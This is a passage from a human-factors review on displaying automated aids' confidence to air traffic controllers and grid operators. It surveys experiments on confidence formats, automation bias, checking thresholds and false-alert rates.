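An air traffic controller needs to know where two aircraft may come too close and how likely that is. Conventional displays mark the point where the planned paths conflict, which becomes out of date as soon as an aircraft leaves its path. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy) describes a 2025 prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that shades the whole area of possible conflict instead.

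The program surrounds each aircraft with an egg-shaped protection zone. It then simulates the flights many times, varying the wind, the aircraft's speed and how long the pilot takes to carry out instructions. The probability of conflict is the share of simulations in which two zones overlap. The map shows areas above 90% in red, 40% to 90% in orange and below 40% in green.

To reduce clutter, the program draws one outline around all the zones of each colour. The outline has no inward curves, so it can include airspace between the zones. A controller who read the shading literally might send an aircraft on a longer detour than necessary. A large area can also look more dangerous than a small one when its size only means that the location of the conflict is less certain.

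A separate window plots altitude against time, where the program combines all possible conflicts into a single red bar. A conflict that appears green on the map can appear red in this window, because colour represents probability on the map but only marks the protected zone in the window.

Ten people reviewed the prototype in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. Eight were air traffic scientists, including two qualified controllers, one of whom was still working as a controller. The other two reviewers were master's students. On a scale from 1 to 10, the maps averaged 8.9 for conveying conflict information, the highest score of any feature. Half the reviewers rated the altitude view at 6 or below. Six gave the colour coding at least 8, but three gave it between 3 and 5. Several reviewers rightly warned that green suggests safety, even though a green area on this map can have a 39% chance of conflict.

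Reviewers also complained that the shaded areas could take more than 10 seconds to update. During that time, a controller would see a probability based on earlier traffic positions. The ratings measure opinions about the display. Nöhren and colleagues did not test whether reviewers understood the probabilities or whether controllers separated aircraft better with the map.

### Words, categories and their cut-offs

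Words such as "likely" are quick to say and need no arithmetic, but one dispatcher may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%. A small set of fixed labels, such as low, medium and high, looks more precise but has the same problem unless everyone knows what range of probabilities each label covers.

The boundaries between confidence labels differ widely between systems. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) tested ways of showing confidence and treated 25% as low, 50% as neutral and 75% as high, but 75% would be moderate under the DLR cut-offs. Someone moving from one system to the other would see the same probability under a different label, with nothing on the screen to explain the change. A "high" label at 75% would also be a poor guide for a grid operator, because one in four plans with that rating would fail.

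Categories also hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences at its edges. The DLR map shows 41% and 89% in the same orange, while a move from 89% to 91% turns an area red. If the probability hovers around 90%, the colour may flicker between orange and red. A designer can prevent this by changing the colour only after the probability has moved a few points past the boundary, though the colour will then sometimes be slightly out of date.

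Cut-offs are easiest to defend when they follow from what the operator should do. Suppose that accepting a wrong plan does 9 units of harm, rejecting a right one does 1 unit, and checking a plan costs 0.45 units in time and delay but always gives the correct answer. If the tool's confidence is calibrated and equals p, the expected costs are:

- accepting without a check: 9 × (1 − p)
- rejecting without a check: p
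- checking: 0.45

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when confidence is above 95%, rejecting when it is below 45%, and checking in between. The three categories could then read "accept", "check" and "reject". If a deadline doubles the loss from checking to 0.90, the middle band disappears and 90% becomes the only cut-off. The right boundaries depend on the stakes and the time available, so a company has to choose them for each kind of decision rather than copy them from another system. It also has to print them on the display and teach them to users. Real checks miss some errors, which would narrow the middle band.

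### Colours, icons and trend lines

A colour draws the eye faster than a sentence, but people have to learn what it refers to. On the DLR map, red means that a conflict is very likely. Most people would expect red beside a recommended switching plan to mean that the plan is doubtful. A supervisor with both displays could see red both for a warning that is almost certainly right and for advice that is probably wrong. Price similarly notes that red stood for danger in an earlier target-detection experiment, and that the colours would have to be reversed in a task where finding a target is good news.

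Icons carry the same risk. Price tested simple cartoon faces that looked sad at 25%, neutral at 50% and happy at 75%. A happy face beside a forecast might mean either that the tool is confident or that the forecast is good news. When a tool is 95% sure that a line will overload, neither a smile nor a frown is clearly right. A tick may also discourage the operator from checking the forecast, because it looks as if someone has already checked it.

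A trend line shows whether confidence is rising or falling, which a single figure cannot. An experiment with pilots on aircraft icing used this format. The line does not show why confidence changed. Forecasts usually become more certain as the event gets closer, so a rising line may mean only that less time remains. An operator could mistake that for an improving situation, or extend the line into the future as if it were a forecast. A second line showing the usual confidence at each lead time would help operators distinguish the effect of less time remaining from a real improvement.

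### How quickly people read each format

An operator often has only a moment to look at a confidence signal while doing something else. In an experiment with 29 young adults, Price measured how much attention different formats require. Participants saw one of three confidence levels shown as a number, bar, pie chart, colour, category label or face, and pressed a key to say which level it was. Each format except the plain number appeared both with and without the percentage. Participants did the task once on its own and once while playing a block-matching game similar to Tetris.

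These are the average times in seconds without the game:

| Format | Graphic or label only | With the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Number | – | 1.12 |
| Bar | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Category label | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Pie chart | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Face | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Colour | 1.52 | Not stated |

Colour alone was the slowest format, significantly slower than the plain number. Faces were also among the slower formats, although Price had expected people to read them automatically. During the game, participants needed 1.60 seconds for a pie chart with a percentage, compared with 1.98 for the pie chart alone, 1.90 for a face and 2.01 for a category label with a percentage.

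For a grid operator with an hour to choose a plan, mistakes matter more than half a second. Without the game, participants identified the plain number correctly in 5.86 of 6 trials on average, and the pie chart in 5.21. With the game, the averages were 4.07 for the bar, 4.14 for colour and 4.26 for the face, so participants failed on nearly a third of the trials with these formats. Colour with a percentage did better, at 4.79. Some failures may have occurred because the image disappeared before the participant answered, as Price had told participants to put the game first. The dissertation also gives conflicting averages for several formats (5.36 as well as 4.79 for colour with a percentage), so small differences between formats deserve little weight.

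The task tested recognition rather than understanding. Participants had a sheet showing what every image stood for, so they could press the key for 75% without knowing what the system was 75% sure about. In the mill trial, experienced operators had questions about what the system's confidence referred to.

In a second experiment, Price asked 100 young adults to choose a prescription drug plan from a table of 15, with help from a tool that recommended one. Separate groups of 20 saw the tool's confidence as a number, pie chart, category label or face, or saw no confidence at all. The format had no significant effect on trust, acceptance of advice, accuracy or speed. However, the pie charts and category labels also included the percentage, so three of the four groups shown the tool's confidence saw it as a percentage. Participants could also check each recommendation against the table, which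 made the confidence display less important. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that adding a graphic to a number will improve decisions, but the result does not show that a colour or a blurred band works as well as a number.

### Limits in a control room

A confidence signal shares the screen with measurements, forecasts and alarms. Ljungberg and Kjellberg kept their main view simple by removing grid lines and chart borders, putting past accuracy on a second screen and hiding explanations behind icons that open when the user points at them. However, an operator in a hurry may never open the second screen. Extra windows also caused trouble in the DLR prototype, where most reviewers rated the controls for showing and hiding them between 4 and 7, and one gave them a 2. The figure needed for the decision and the outcome it refers to should therefore stay in the main view, while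 longer explanations can go behind an icon.

Operators could confuse colour-coded confidence with alarms. When Ljungberg and Kjellberg observed operators at work, alarms differed in colour and sound according to their importance and were the main trigger for action. Most alarms that day required no correction, so the operators acknowledged and cleared them. If low confidence appeared in an alarm colour, operators might treat it as an emergency or learn to dismiss it as they do routine alarms. It would be safer to keep alarm colours for alarms and show confidence in neutral shades, with a number or a pattern.

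Neutral shades also help people with colour blindness, many of whom struggle to tell red from green. Price excluded colour-blind people from both experiments, so even the poor results for colour came from people who could see the differences. Any display that uses colour needs a second cue, such as a printed percentage, a distinct shape or a position on a scale. Designers can test the second cue by viewing the display in greyscale.

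Operators at the mill said they made harder decisions with colleagues and the shift leader. In a shared control room, an explanation that appears only when one person hovers over it with a mouse is hidden from everyone else. People can repeat "90% likely to stay within limits until 16:00" across the room or over the phone, but they can't read out a blur, and "it's orange" helps only if the listener knows the cut-offs. Teams at the plant had also developed different ways of working, which is another reason to print the cut-offs on the display instead of relying on each team's habits.

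### Which format suits which decision

None of the three projects tested confidence formats on the decisions of working infrastructure operators, so much of the advice below rests on judgement.

| Decision | Suitable format | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one recommended action | A percentage for a named outcome, with the number of past cases behind it | Evidence from students that plain numbers are quick and accurate to read, and from four mill operators that the figure needs context. A medical study supports showing the record. |
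| Choose when to act before a limit is reached | A forecast with a clearly marked range, the limit drawn in and the chance of crossing it | Mill operators asked for a comparison with the target. Preferring marked edges to blur is a judgement. |
| Decide which airspace or part of a grid to avoid | Shaded areas with probabilities printed on them | Ten reviewers liked the DLR maps, but nobody tested understanding. Adding numbers is the DLR researchers' suggestion. |
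| Sort many warnings in little time | Two or three labels tied to actions, with the cut-offs visible | Judgement. Students read labels quickly, but slowed down when they had a second task. |
| Follow a developing situation | A trend line, with the usual confidence at each lead time for comparison | Judgement. |
| Agree on a decision as a team | A short sentence with a number, worded identically on every screen | Judgement. |

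For the switching plan, the main view could show "90% likely to keep all lines within limits until 16:00; 10% likely to overload a line", followed by "180 of 200 similar plans succeeded". A small chart below could show the forecast, its 80% range and the 100% limit. The operator could read the sentence aloud to a colleague and use the chart to see how close the plan comes to the limit.

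## How a stated confidence level changes what people accept

People can read a confidence figure correctly and still accept wrong advice. One experiment with pilots found that the figure clearly improved decisions, while several with students found no benefit.

### Pilots flying into ice

Ice can make an aircraft stall, so a pilot has to recognise it and respond quickly. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots using either display did worse than those without an aid, and those given commands did worst.

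McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a confidence signal could reduce this damage. They gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a graph of its current confidence, which changed with conditions.

The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups knew the aid could be wrong, so the benefit came from learning when it was likely to be wrong.

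*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports, however, that a common strategy among the pilots was to disagree with all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. This did little harm, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice.

### Students choosing vehicles

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment with 131 undergraduates. On each of 200 trials, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of trials. For 67 students, it also labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned meant 90% and 60% confidence. The other 64 saw no label. After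 every trial, both groups found out whether they and the software had been right.

The labels had no overall effect on the hit rate, the correct rejection rate, sensitivity (d′), speed, workload or trust. However, when the label was "somewhat confident", the students caught more errors but also rejected more good advice, and they took longer and reported a higher workload. Their response bias (c) shifted strongly between the two labels, while d′ did not differ significantly. The two labels appeared equally often, so these shifts roughly cancelled out over the whole session.

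In half the trials, each student also saw a display of the software's reasoning. The display showed which vehicle the software rated better on each criterion and how the scores had been adjusted for rain and other conditions. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so an attentive student could find the mistake. The display raised d′, sped up correct decisions and reduced workload.

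The gain in d′ came from people accepting more right advice, as the correct rejection rate did not change. This also moves c towards agreement. If a student's hit rate rises from 80% to 88% and the student still accepts 33% of wrong advice, d′ rises from 1.28 to about 1.61 and c falls from −0.20 to about −0.37. The student agrees more readily overall but accepts no more wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues nevertheless warn that transparency can encourage over-reliance, citing an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency lowered the correct rejection rate.

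A low-confidence label made students more reluctant to agree, whether or not they could see the reasoning. The researchers had expected the label to prompt students to study the reasoning more closely, but they found no sign of this.

### Why the pilots gained and the students did not

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. The table applies each experiment's labels to a choice between two options where the two kinds of error are equally harmful. It treats high and low confidence as equally common, which was true for the students but is an assumption for the pilots.

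| | Pilots' signal | Students' labels |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence advice is right | 89% | 90% |
| Low-confidence advice is right | 25% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if a person accepts all advice | 57% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if a person accepts high-confidence advice and rejects the rest | 82% | 65% |
| Correct decisions by a person with d′ = 1.28 who sees no confidence signal | 74% | 80% |
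| Correct decisions by the same person with the signal | 85% | 83% |

Rejecting all low-confidence advice raises accuracy by 25 points with the pilots' signal but lowers it by 10 with the students' labels. When advice is right 60% of the time, ignoring it improves accuracy only if the person's own judgement is right more often.

The last two rows describe someone who also judges each piece of advice independently and always uses the best cut-off. This person gains about 11 points from the pilots' signal but only two or three from the students' labels. An experiment with groups of 64 and 67 could easily have missed so small an improvement, even if the students had used the labels perfectly. The null result therefore shows that these labels had little value in this task, not that confidence signals never help.

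The pilots' success is also a weaker precedent than it looks. If a tool chooses between two options and is right only 25% of the time, the other option is right 75% of the time, and a well-designed tool would recommend that one instead. A calibrated two-way recommendation should therefore never fall below 50% confidence, which would remove the easy gain from rejecting low-confidence advice.

Grid operators choose among thousands of switching plans, and the best one available might have only a 25% chance of working. Rejecting it would not produce a better one. The operator may need to prepare a fallback instead, such as asking a power station to reduce its output.

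Operators' own judgement may also be worse when the tool's confidence is low. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned confidence labels at random within the right and wrong recommendations, so "somewhat confident" trials were no harder for the students than any others. But in a storm, both the tool and the operator may struggle. An operator who is usually right 80% of the time might then be right only 55% of the time, and would do worse by setting aside advice that is 60% likely to be right.

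### When people are less accurate than the aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested a more reliable aid on people recruited from an Australian university. Participants judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with a split of about 52 to 48. The aid was right 93% of the time. In one experiment it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, while in another it gave only the colour.

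The aid raised d′ by 0.48 when it showed the number with the colour and by 0.55 when it showed the colour alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.27 in favour of the number to 0.41 in favour of the colour alone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the number and added a points score to motivate people, the gain was 0.58.

According to the researchers' models, someone who combined all the information perfectly would have gained only about 0.3 more from the number than from the colour alone. The interval nearly reaches that figure, so the comparison cannot rule out that the number had most of its possible benefit. More clearly, people used the advice poorly in every version. In the first experiment, their d′ was about 0.75 below what they could have achieved from the colour alone. They were right about 90% of the time with the aid's help, and would have done better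 by always agreeing with it.

The number itself was hard to interpret. A participant might see "Orange 2.14", knowing only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Under the formula that generated the numbers, 2.14 meant a 99.8% chance of being right and 0.2 meant about 65%. But when Bartlett and McCarley tried other formats in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), neither percentages nor odds such as 39 to 1 improved people's use of the aid, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

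*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by the same researchers, found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time helped people tell the images apart, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not. In the 2017 experiments, people were right about 84% of the time without help. Someone that accurate has little to gain from advice that is right 60% of the time, which fits the arithmetic for the vehicle task.

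### Does a second task make the signal more useful?

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that having only one task was another reason their students did not benefit. In the experiments where alarms with several levels worked better than simple ones, people also had to do a second task by hand. The icing pilots, too, had to fly the aircraft while judging the aid's advice. A busy person has less time to verify advice and may depend more on a confidence signal.

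This cannot be the whole explanation, because the students did respond to the labels. Their willingness to agree changed sharply from one label to the other, but d′ did not improve. A second task can also make the signal harder to read. In Price's experiment, students who played a game at the same time failed to identify nearly a third of the confidence levels in some formats.

A more plausible version of the explanation is that the signal helps people decide where to spend limited time. Each student had 25 seconds per trial and could not carry unused time over to another recommendation, but a control room operator can. If a plan marked 98% needs no check, the operator can spend the five minutes that check would have taken on a plan marked 70%, and find more errors with the same total effort.

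Neither experiment varied the second task and the accuracy of low-confidence advice separately, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The explanation based on accuracy has stronger support, because it predicts a large gain for the pilots and almost none for the students without assuming anything about workload. A company that wants to know whether a confidence signal will help its dispatchers should first find out how often the system's low-confidence advice is right.

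### When a check is worth its cost

An operator who cannot check everything needs a rule for what to check. Let p be the confidence in a piece of advice and L the loss if the operator accepts it and it is wrong. Let k be the cost of a check and d the chance that the check finds an error when there is one. (This d is unrelated to d′.)

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With a check, the operator pays k and still suffers from any errors that the check misses, so the expected loss is k + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

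(1 − p) × L × d > k

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 units (L), a check uses 5 units (k), and the check finds 80% of errors (d). When the stated confidence is 90%, checking avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 × 0.8 = 8 units, which is more than the 5 it uses. At 98%, it avoids only 1.6 units, so the operator should skip the check. Checking is worthwhile when the stated confidence is below 1 − k / (L × d), which is 93.75% in this example.

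The dividing line moves a long way when the circumstances change:

| Situation | L | d | k | Check advice below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 93.75% |
| A deadline doubles the cost of checking | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 87.5% |
| An error does ten times as much harm | 1,000 | 0.8 | 5 | 99.4% |
| The check finds only one error in ten | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 50% |

An operator could test a switching plan in a simulator that uses the same faulty wind forecast as the AI. The plan will usually pass even if it is unsafe, so the test is a poor use of time. The control room needs a different check, such as comparing the forecast with current wind measurements.

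The rule assumes that the confidence figure is calibrated, that checking never leads the operator to reject good advice, and that finding an error avoids the whole loss. If the fallback plan would still lose 40 units, finding the error saves only 60, so L should be 60 and the threshold falls to just under 90%.

Checks also give operators practice and show whether the tool's stated confidence is still accurate. The rule leaves out these benefits, which are a good reason to check a random sample of high-confidence advice even when the rule doesn't require it.

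### How a "high" label leads to a skipped check

An operator cannot tell from a label such as "high" whether a particular recommendation is worth checking. Suppose a tool marks 100 recommendations "high", of which 75 have a 98% chance of being right and 25 have a 90% chance. The average is 96%, so by the original example an operator who knows only the average should check none of them. But the 25 weaker recommendations account for 2.5 of the 4 expected errors, and each is worth checking. The expected loss from skipping those 25 checks is 75 units higher than from doing them.

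In the vehicle experiment, "highly confident" meant 90%. With the costs in the original example, all of that advice would need to be checked. Yet the students accepted it more readily and decided faster than when the label was "somewhat confident". Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which students knew how reliable the automation was before each block of trials. Seeing the automation's reasoning helped them catch more errors when reliability was low but not when it was high. They may have looked less closely at the reasoning once they knew the automation was usually right.

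A confidence level can lead people into errors even when it is calibrated. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to find targets in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid gave a 75%, 50% or 25% chance that it contained a target. These figures matched how often targets were present. When a clear image had no target, the students still reported a target 63% of the time if the aid had given a 75% chance, and 26% of the time if it had given a 25% chance. Without the aid, they did so 36% of the time.

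The increase in false alarms does not prove that the students used the figures badly. The published averages imply that they were right on about 70% of the clear images marked 75%. Reporting a target every time would have made them right on 75%, so leaning towards "target" made sense if missing a target is as harmful as a false alarm.

The aid's reputation also affected students' responses. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete, but it gave both groups the same confidence figures. For blurred images marked 50%, students with the "advanced" aid raised false alarms 68% of the time, compared with 58% for students with the "obsolete" one. A supplier's claims could influence how much an operator relies on a tool, whatever confidence figure it displays.

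Advice can also weaken the checks people do carry out. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, studied 24 people who each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft would come too close. People still looked at the aircraft, but wrong advice from a 90% reliable aid made them slower and less accurate. In the model that fitted their behaviour, advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, so people took longer to see when the advice was wrong.

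The experiment did not test whether a "high" label strengthens this effect, but if it does, the label lowers d in the checking rule. In the original example, if d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a check of advice at 90% would avoid only 4 units of loss, less than its cost of 5. To prevent this, a control room could have operators form their own view before they see the recommendation, at least for the decisions where an error would do the most harm.

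### When confidence points the right way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right.

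The researchers called the confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. They called it miscalibrated on the seven where wrong advice came with high confidence or right advice with low confidence. Advice on the other five came with medium confidence. Advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

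Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of bias. Automation bias compares how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected themselves. Lower values are better for both.

| | Calibrated puzzles | Miscalibrated puzzles | High confidence | Low confidence |
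|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (odds) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias (odds) | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 5.96 |

When people started with a right answer and received wrong advice, about one in eight abandoned their answer if the advice was marked low confidence, compared with almost one in three if it was marked high confidence. When people started with a wrong answer and received right advice, about 14% corrected themselves if the confidence was low, compared with about 65% if it was high.

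Calibration normally describes a whole record of advice, so a perfectly calibrated tool is still wrong on about 10 of every 100 recommendations it marks as 90% confident. Under Fregosi and colleagues' definition, those 10 would count as miscalibrated. A calibrated tool therefore produces a mixture of the calibrated and miscalibrated conditions, and recalibrating it would not bring its users the full 20 points on every decision.

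The study compares cases where the confidence label matched the advice's correctness (high for correct advice, low for wrong advice) with cases where it didn't. This explains why the automation-bias figures repeat in the table. Only wrong advice can cause automation bias, and wrong advice was "miscalibrated" exactly when its confidence was high, so comparing miscalibrated with calibrated advice is the same as comparing high with low confidence. The conservatism figures nearly repeat for the same reason.

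Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence was miscalibrated. But people who simply followed high-confidence advice and ignored low-confidence advice would have produced the same pattern in the bias figures. Participants let the confidence label guide them even though it was barely better than chance, pointing the right way on eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence and the wrong way on seven.

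The puzzles also appeared in a fixed order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated conditions used different puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 18-point difference may therefore come from the puzzles themselves. For a grid company, the most useful finding is how strongly people followed a label they had no reason to believe was accurate. The company has to establish a label's accuracy before showing it to operators.

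### Trust after a confident error

An operator who accepts a plan marked 95% confident and then sees it fail may treat the next such plan differently. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using an online betting game. Each participant saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI answer and a confidence figure. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result.

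One group saw ordinary confidence figures throughout. A second group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers with stated confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers. The second group bet less on average (about 5 cents, compared with 7) and judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%).

People's judgement recovered faster than their willingness to bet. A later analysis looked only at the questions that came after the confident errors. Up to the 40th question, people who had seen five confident errors judged 86% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for those who had seen none. After the 40th question, the figures were 90% and 92%, but people who had seen the errors still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

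Correct answers given with very low confidence reduced later earnings less than confident errors did. People who saw five of them earned an average of 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 in the group that saw neither. Confident errors also reduced trust on other topics. When the errors concerned only mathematics or only trivia, people placed lower bets on both kinds of question, though the drop was larger for the kind with the errors. In a control room, confident errors about wind could similarly make operators doubt the same tool's advice about demand.

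Dhuliawala and colleagues' game probably exaggerates the damage, because every answer with confidence above 55% was right in the ordinary phases. Participants could learn that confident answers were never wrong, and then they saw the five errors. Users of a calibrated tool would see occasional confident errors from the start. If the tool marks 20 recommendations a day at 95%, they should expect about one of them to be wrong. Trainers can tell operators this before they see their first confident error.

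Operators are sometimes right to trust a tool less. If a tool claims 95% accuracy, five confident errors in a row would be very unlikely by chance and might be the first sign of a failed sensor or a change in conditions. Operators should then rely on it less, but lower trust becomes harmful if they keep rejecting good advice after engineers repair the fault. The engineers should tell operators what went wrong, which recommendations it affected and how accurate the tool has been since the repair. The betting game did not test whether such an explanation restores trust.

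### From students to trained operators

Of these groups, the instructor pilots are the most like infrastructure operators. They were professionals who had to judge the advice while doing a demanding task, and McGuirl and Sarter measured stalls rather than opinions. But each group had only 15 pilots, and diagnosing ice takes much less time than planning a day's switching operations on a power grid.

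Studies that use students or puzzles are better at showing how people respond to a confidence signal than at predicting how well operators will perform with it. In a simple task, researchers can control which advice is wrong and collect hundreds of decisions, which is almost impossible on a working grid. In all the experiments where stated confidence varied, people accepted more advice when it was higher. This probably also applies to trained operators, since the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study also treated high- and low-confidence advice differently.

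The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Operators know their own part of the grid and may find errors that a student would miss, which would raise d in the checking rule. They also have more to lose from a wrong decision and a professional duty to check. Tatasciore and colleagues note that novices differ from experts in skill and motivation, and that experts often supervise automation instead of responding to a series of separate recommendations.

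Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be in a control room. The vehicle software was wrong on a quarter of trials and the puzzle adviser on half, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Accurate tools encourage over-reliance, so trained staff could over-rely on a good tool more than the less skilled students did on a poor one.

The students in the vehicle task saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how often each label was right. Grid operators rarely get such feedback, so they may have to trust that "95%" is accurate unless the company shows them how often the tool has been right.

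## Alerts and handovers triggered by low confidence

A permanent confidence figure helps only if the operator looks at it, and control room operators already have many figures to monitor. A tool can instead alert the operator only when its confidence falls below a threshold. The alert may be a warning, a request to choose between plans, or a handover, in which the tool stops acting and a person takes control. This demands less of the operator's attention, but it works only if the tool's confidence falls when its advice gets worse.

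### Threshold, lead time, message and fallback

The confidence threshold determines how many alerts an operator gets and how many errors they flag. Suppose a calibrated tool makes 100 recommendations a day: 70 at 98% confidence, 20 at 90% and 10 at 60%. On average, 7.4 of them will be wrong. Alerting below 80% confidence produces 10 alerts, which flag 4 of the expected errors. Alerting below 95% produces 30 alerts and flags 6. The 20 additional alerts flag only two more expected errors, but they may still be worthwhile under the checking rule if an error does enough harm.

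Confidence that hovers around the threshold can set off repeated alerts. Requiring two low readings in a row prevents most of them, but if the tool updates every five minutes, it also delays every genuine alert by five minutes.

Lead time has to cover the whole period from the alert until the remedy takes effect. If an operator needs 20 minutes to study the problem and the remedy takes another 15 to work, the alert must come at least 35 minutes before the overload. An earlier alert leaves more time but relies on a less certain forecast, so more of the alerts will be false.

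An alert should state what is at risk, the cause and the deadline for a decision, because an operator who sees only "low confidence" has to find these out before starting work. For example, an alert might read, "Confidence in the 16:00 switching plan has fallen from 92% to 60% because wind is below forecast. The northern line may overload at 16:00. Choose a plan by 15:40."

The designer must also decide what happens if nobody responds. A train can usually stop, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state, and a tool that stops acting may leave a line overloaded. Operators could approve a conservative action at the start of the shift, such as lowering one power station's output. If nobody responds by the deadline, the system would carry out that action while calling the supervisor. The fallback should not depend on the data that caused the doubt. The hydrogen-leak forecaster's emergency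 shutdown, for example, works directly from sensor readings.

### Why most alerts can be false

Dangerous situations are rare in a well-run control room, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose 1% of situations are dangerous, and a tool detects 90% of those but also gives an alert in 5% of safe situations. In 10,000 situations, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
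|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are real. In general, if p is the share of situations that are dangerous, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help. Only 17% of alerts would be real, because most alerts come from the 9,900 safe situations. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes more misses. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for d′, making half of this tool's alerts real would lower the detection rate to about 68%, so the tool would miss about 32 of the 100 dangerous situations instead of 10.

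The chance that an alert is real also changes from day to day. If a storm makes 10% of situations dangerous and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, two alerts in three are real. An operator who has learned on calm days that alerts rarely matter will respond too slowly in the storm.

### What operators learn from false alerts and silence

People who hear many false alerts respond to alerts more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites a finding that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic conflict detectors may be false. A controller who ignores most of these false alarms isn't necessarily careless, but the habit carries over to real ones.

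Operators also learn from the absence of alerts. In the example above, 9,405 of the 9,415 situations without an alert are safe, so an operator who assumes a situation is safe when there is no alert is right 99.9% of the time. But one in ten dangerous situations occurs without an alert, and operators who have stopped checking the underlying measurements are unlikely to notice these.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, so the operator can safely pay less attention when there is no alert, but it also produces more false alerts that interrupt other work. Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a simple substitute for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target. At the same time, they watched a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would come within 3 nautical miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds.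 An alert that was right about 75% of the time helped them find the conflicts.

In the first experiment, false alerts and misses were equally common. The second used a lower threshold, which produced four false alerts for every miss. Pilots in the second experiment were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with an average d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, which fits the cry-wolf effect.

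Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a low threshold can be worth the extra false alerts. But they could not fully explain the large gain in d′, which came from comparing two different groups of pilots. About half of the aircraft were also on a conflicting course, so roughly 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were real. The researchers warn against assuming the same benefit where real events are rare and fewer than half of the alerts are real, as in the control-room example.

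### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the danger is, so an operator can treat a probable danger differently from an unlikely one. Suppose the tool in the example marked its alerts as urgent in 60 of the dangerous situations and 50 of the safe ones. An urgent alert would then be real 55% of the time. The other 475 alerts would be real only 6% of the time, and the operator could check them when they had time.

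The lower level is also where this design can fail, because operators could easily learn to ignore alerts that are false 94% of the time. If they did, they would miss the 30 dangerous situations at this level as well as the 10 that produce no alert, or 40 out of 100.

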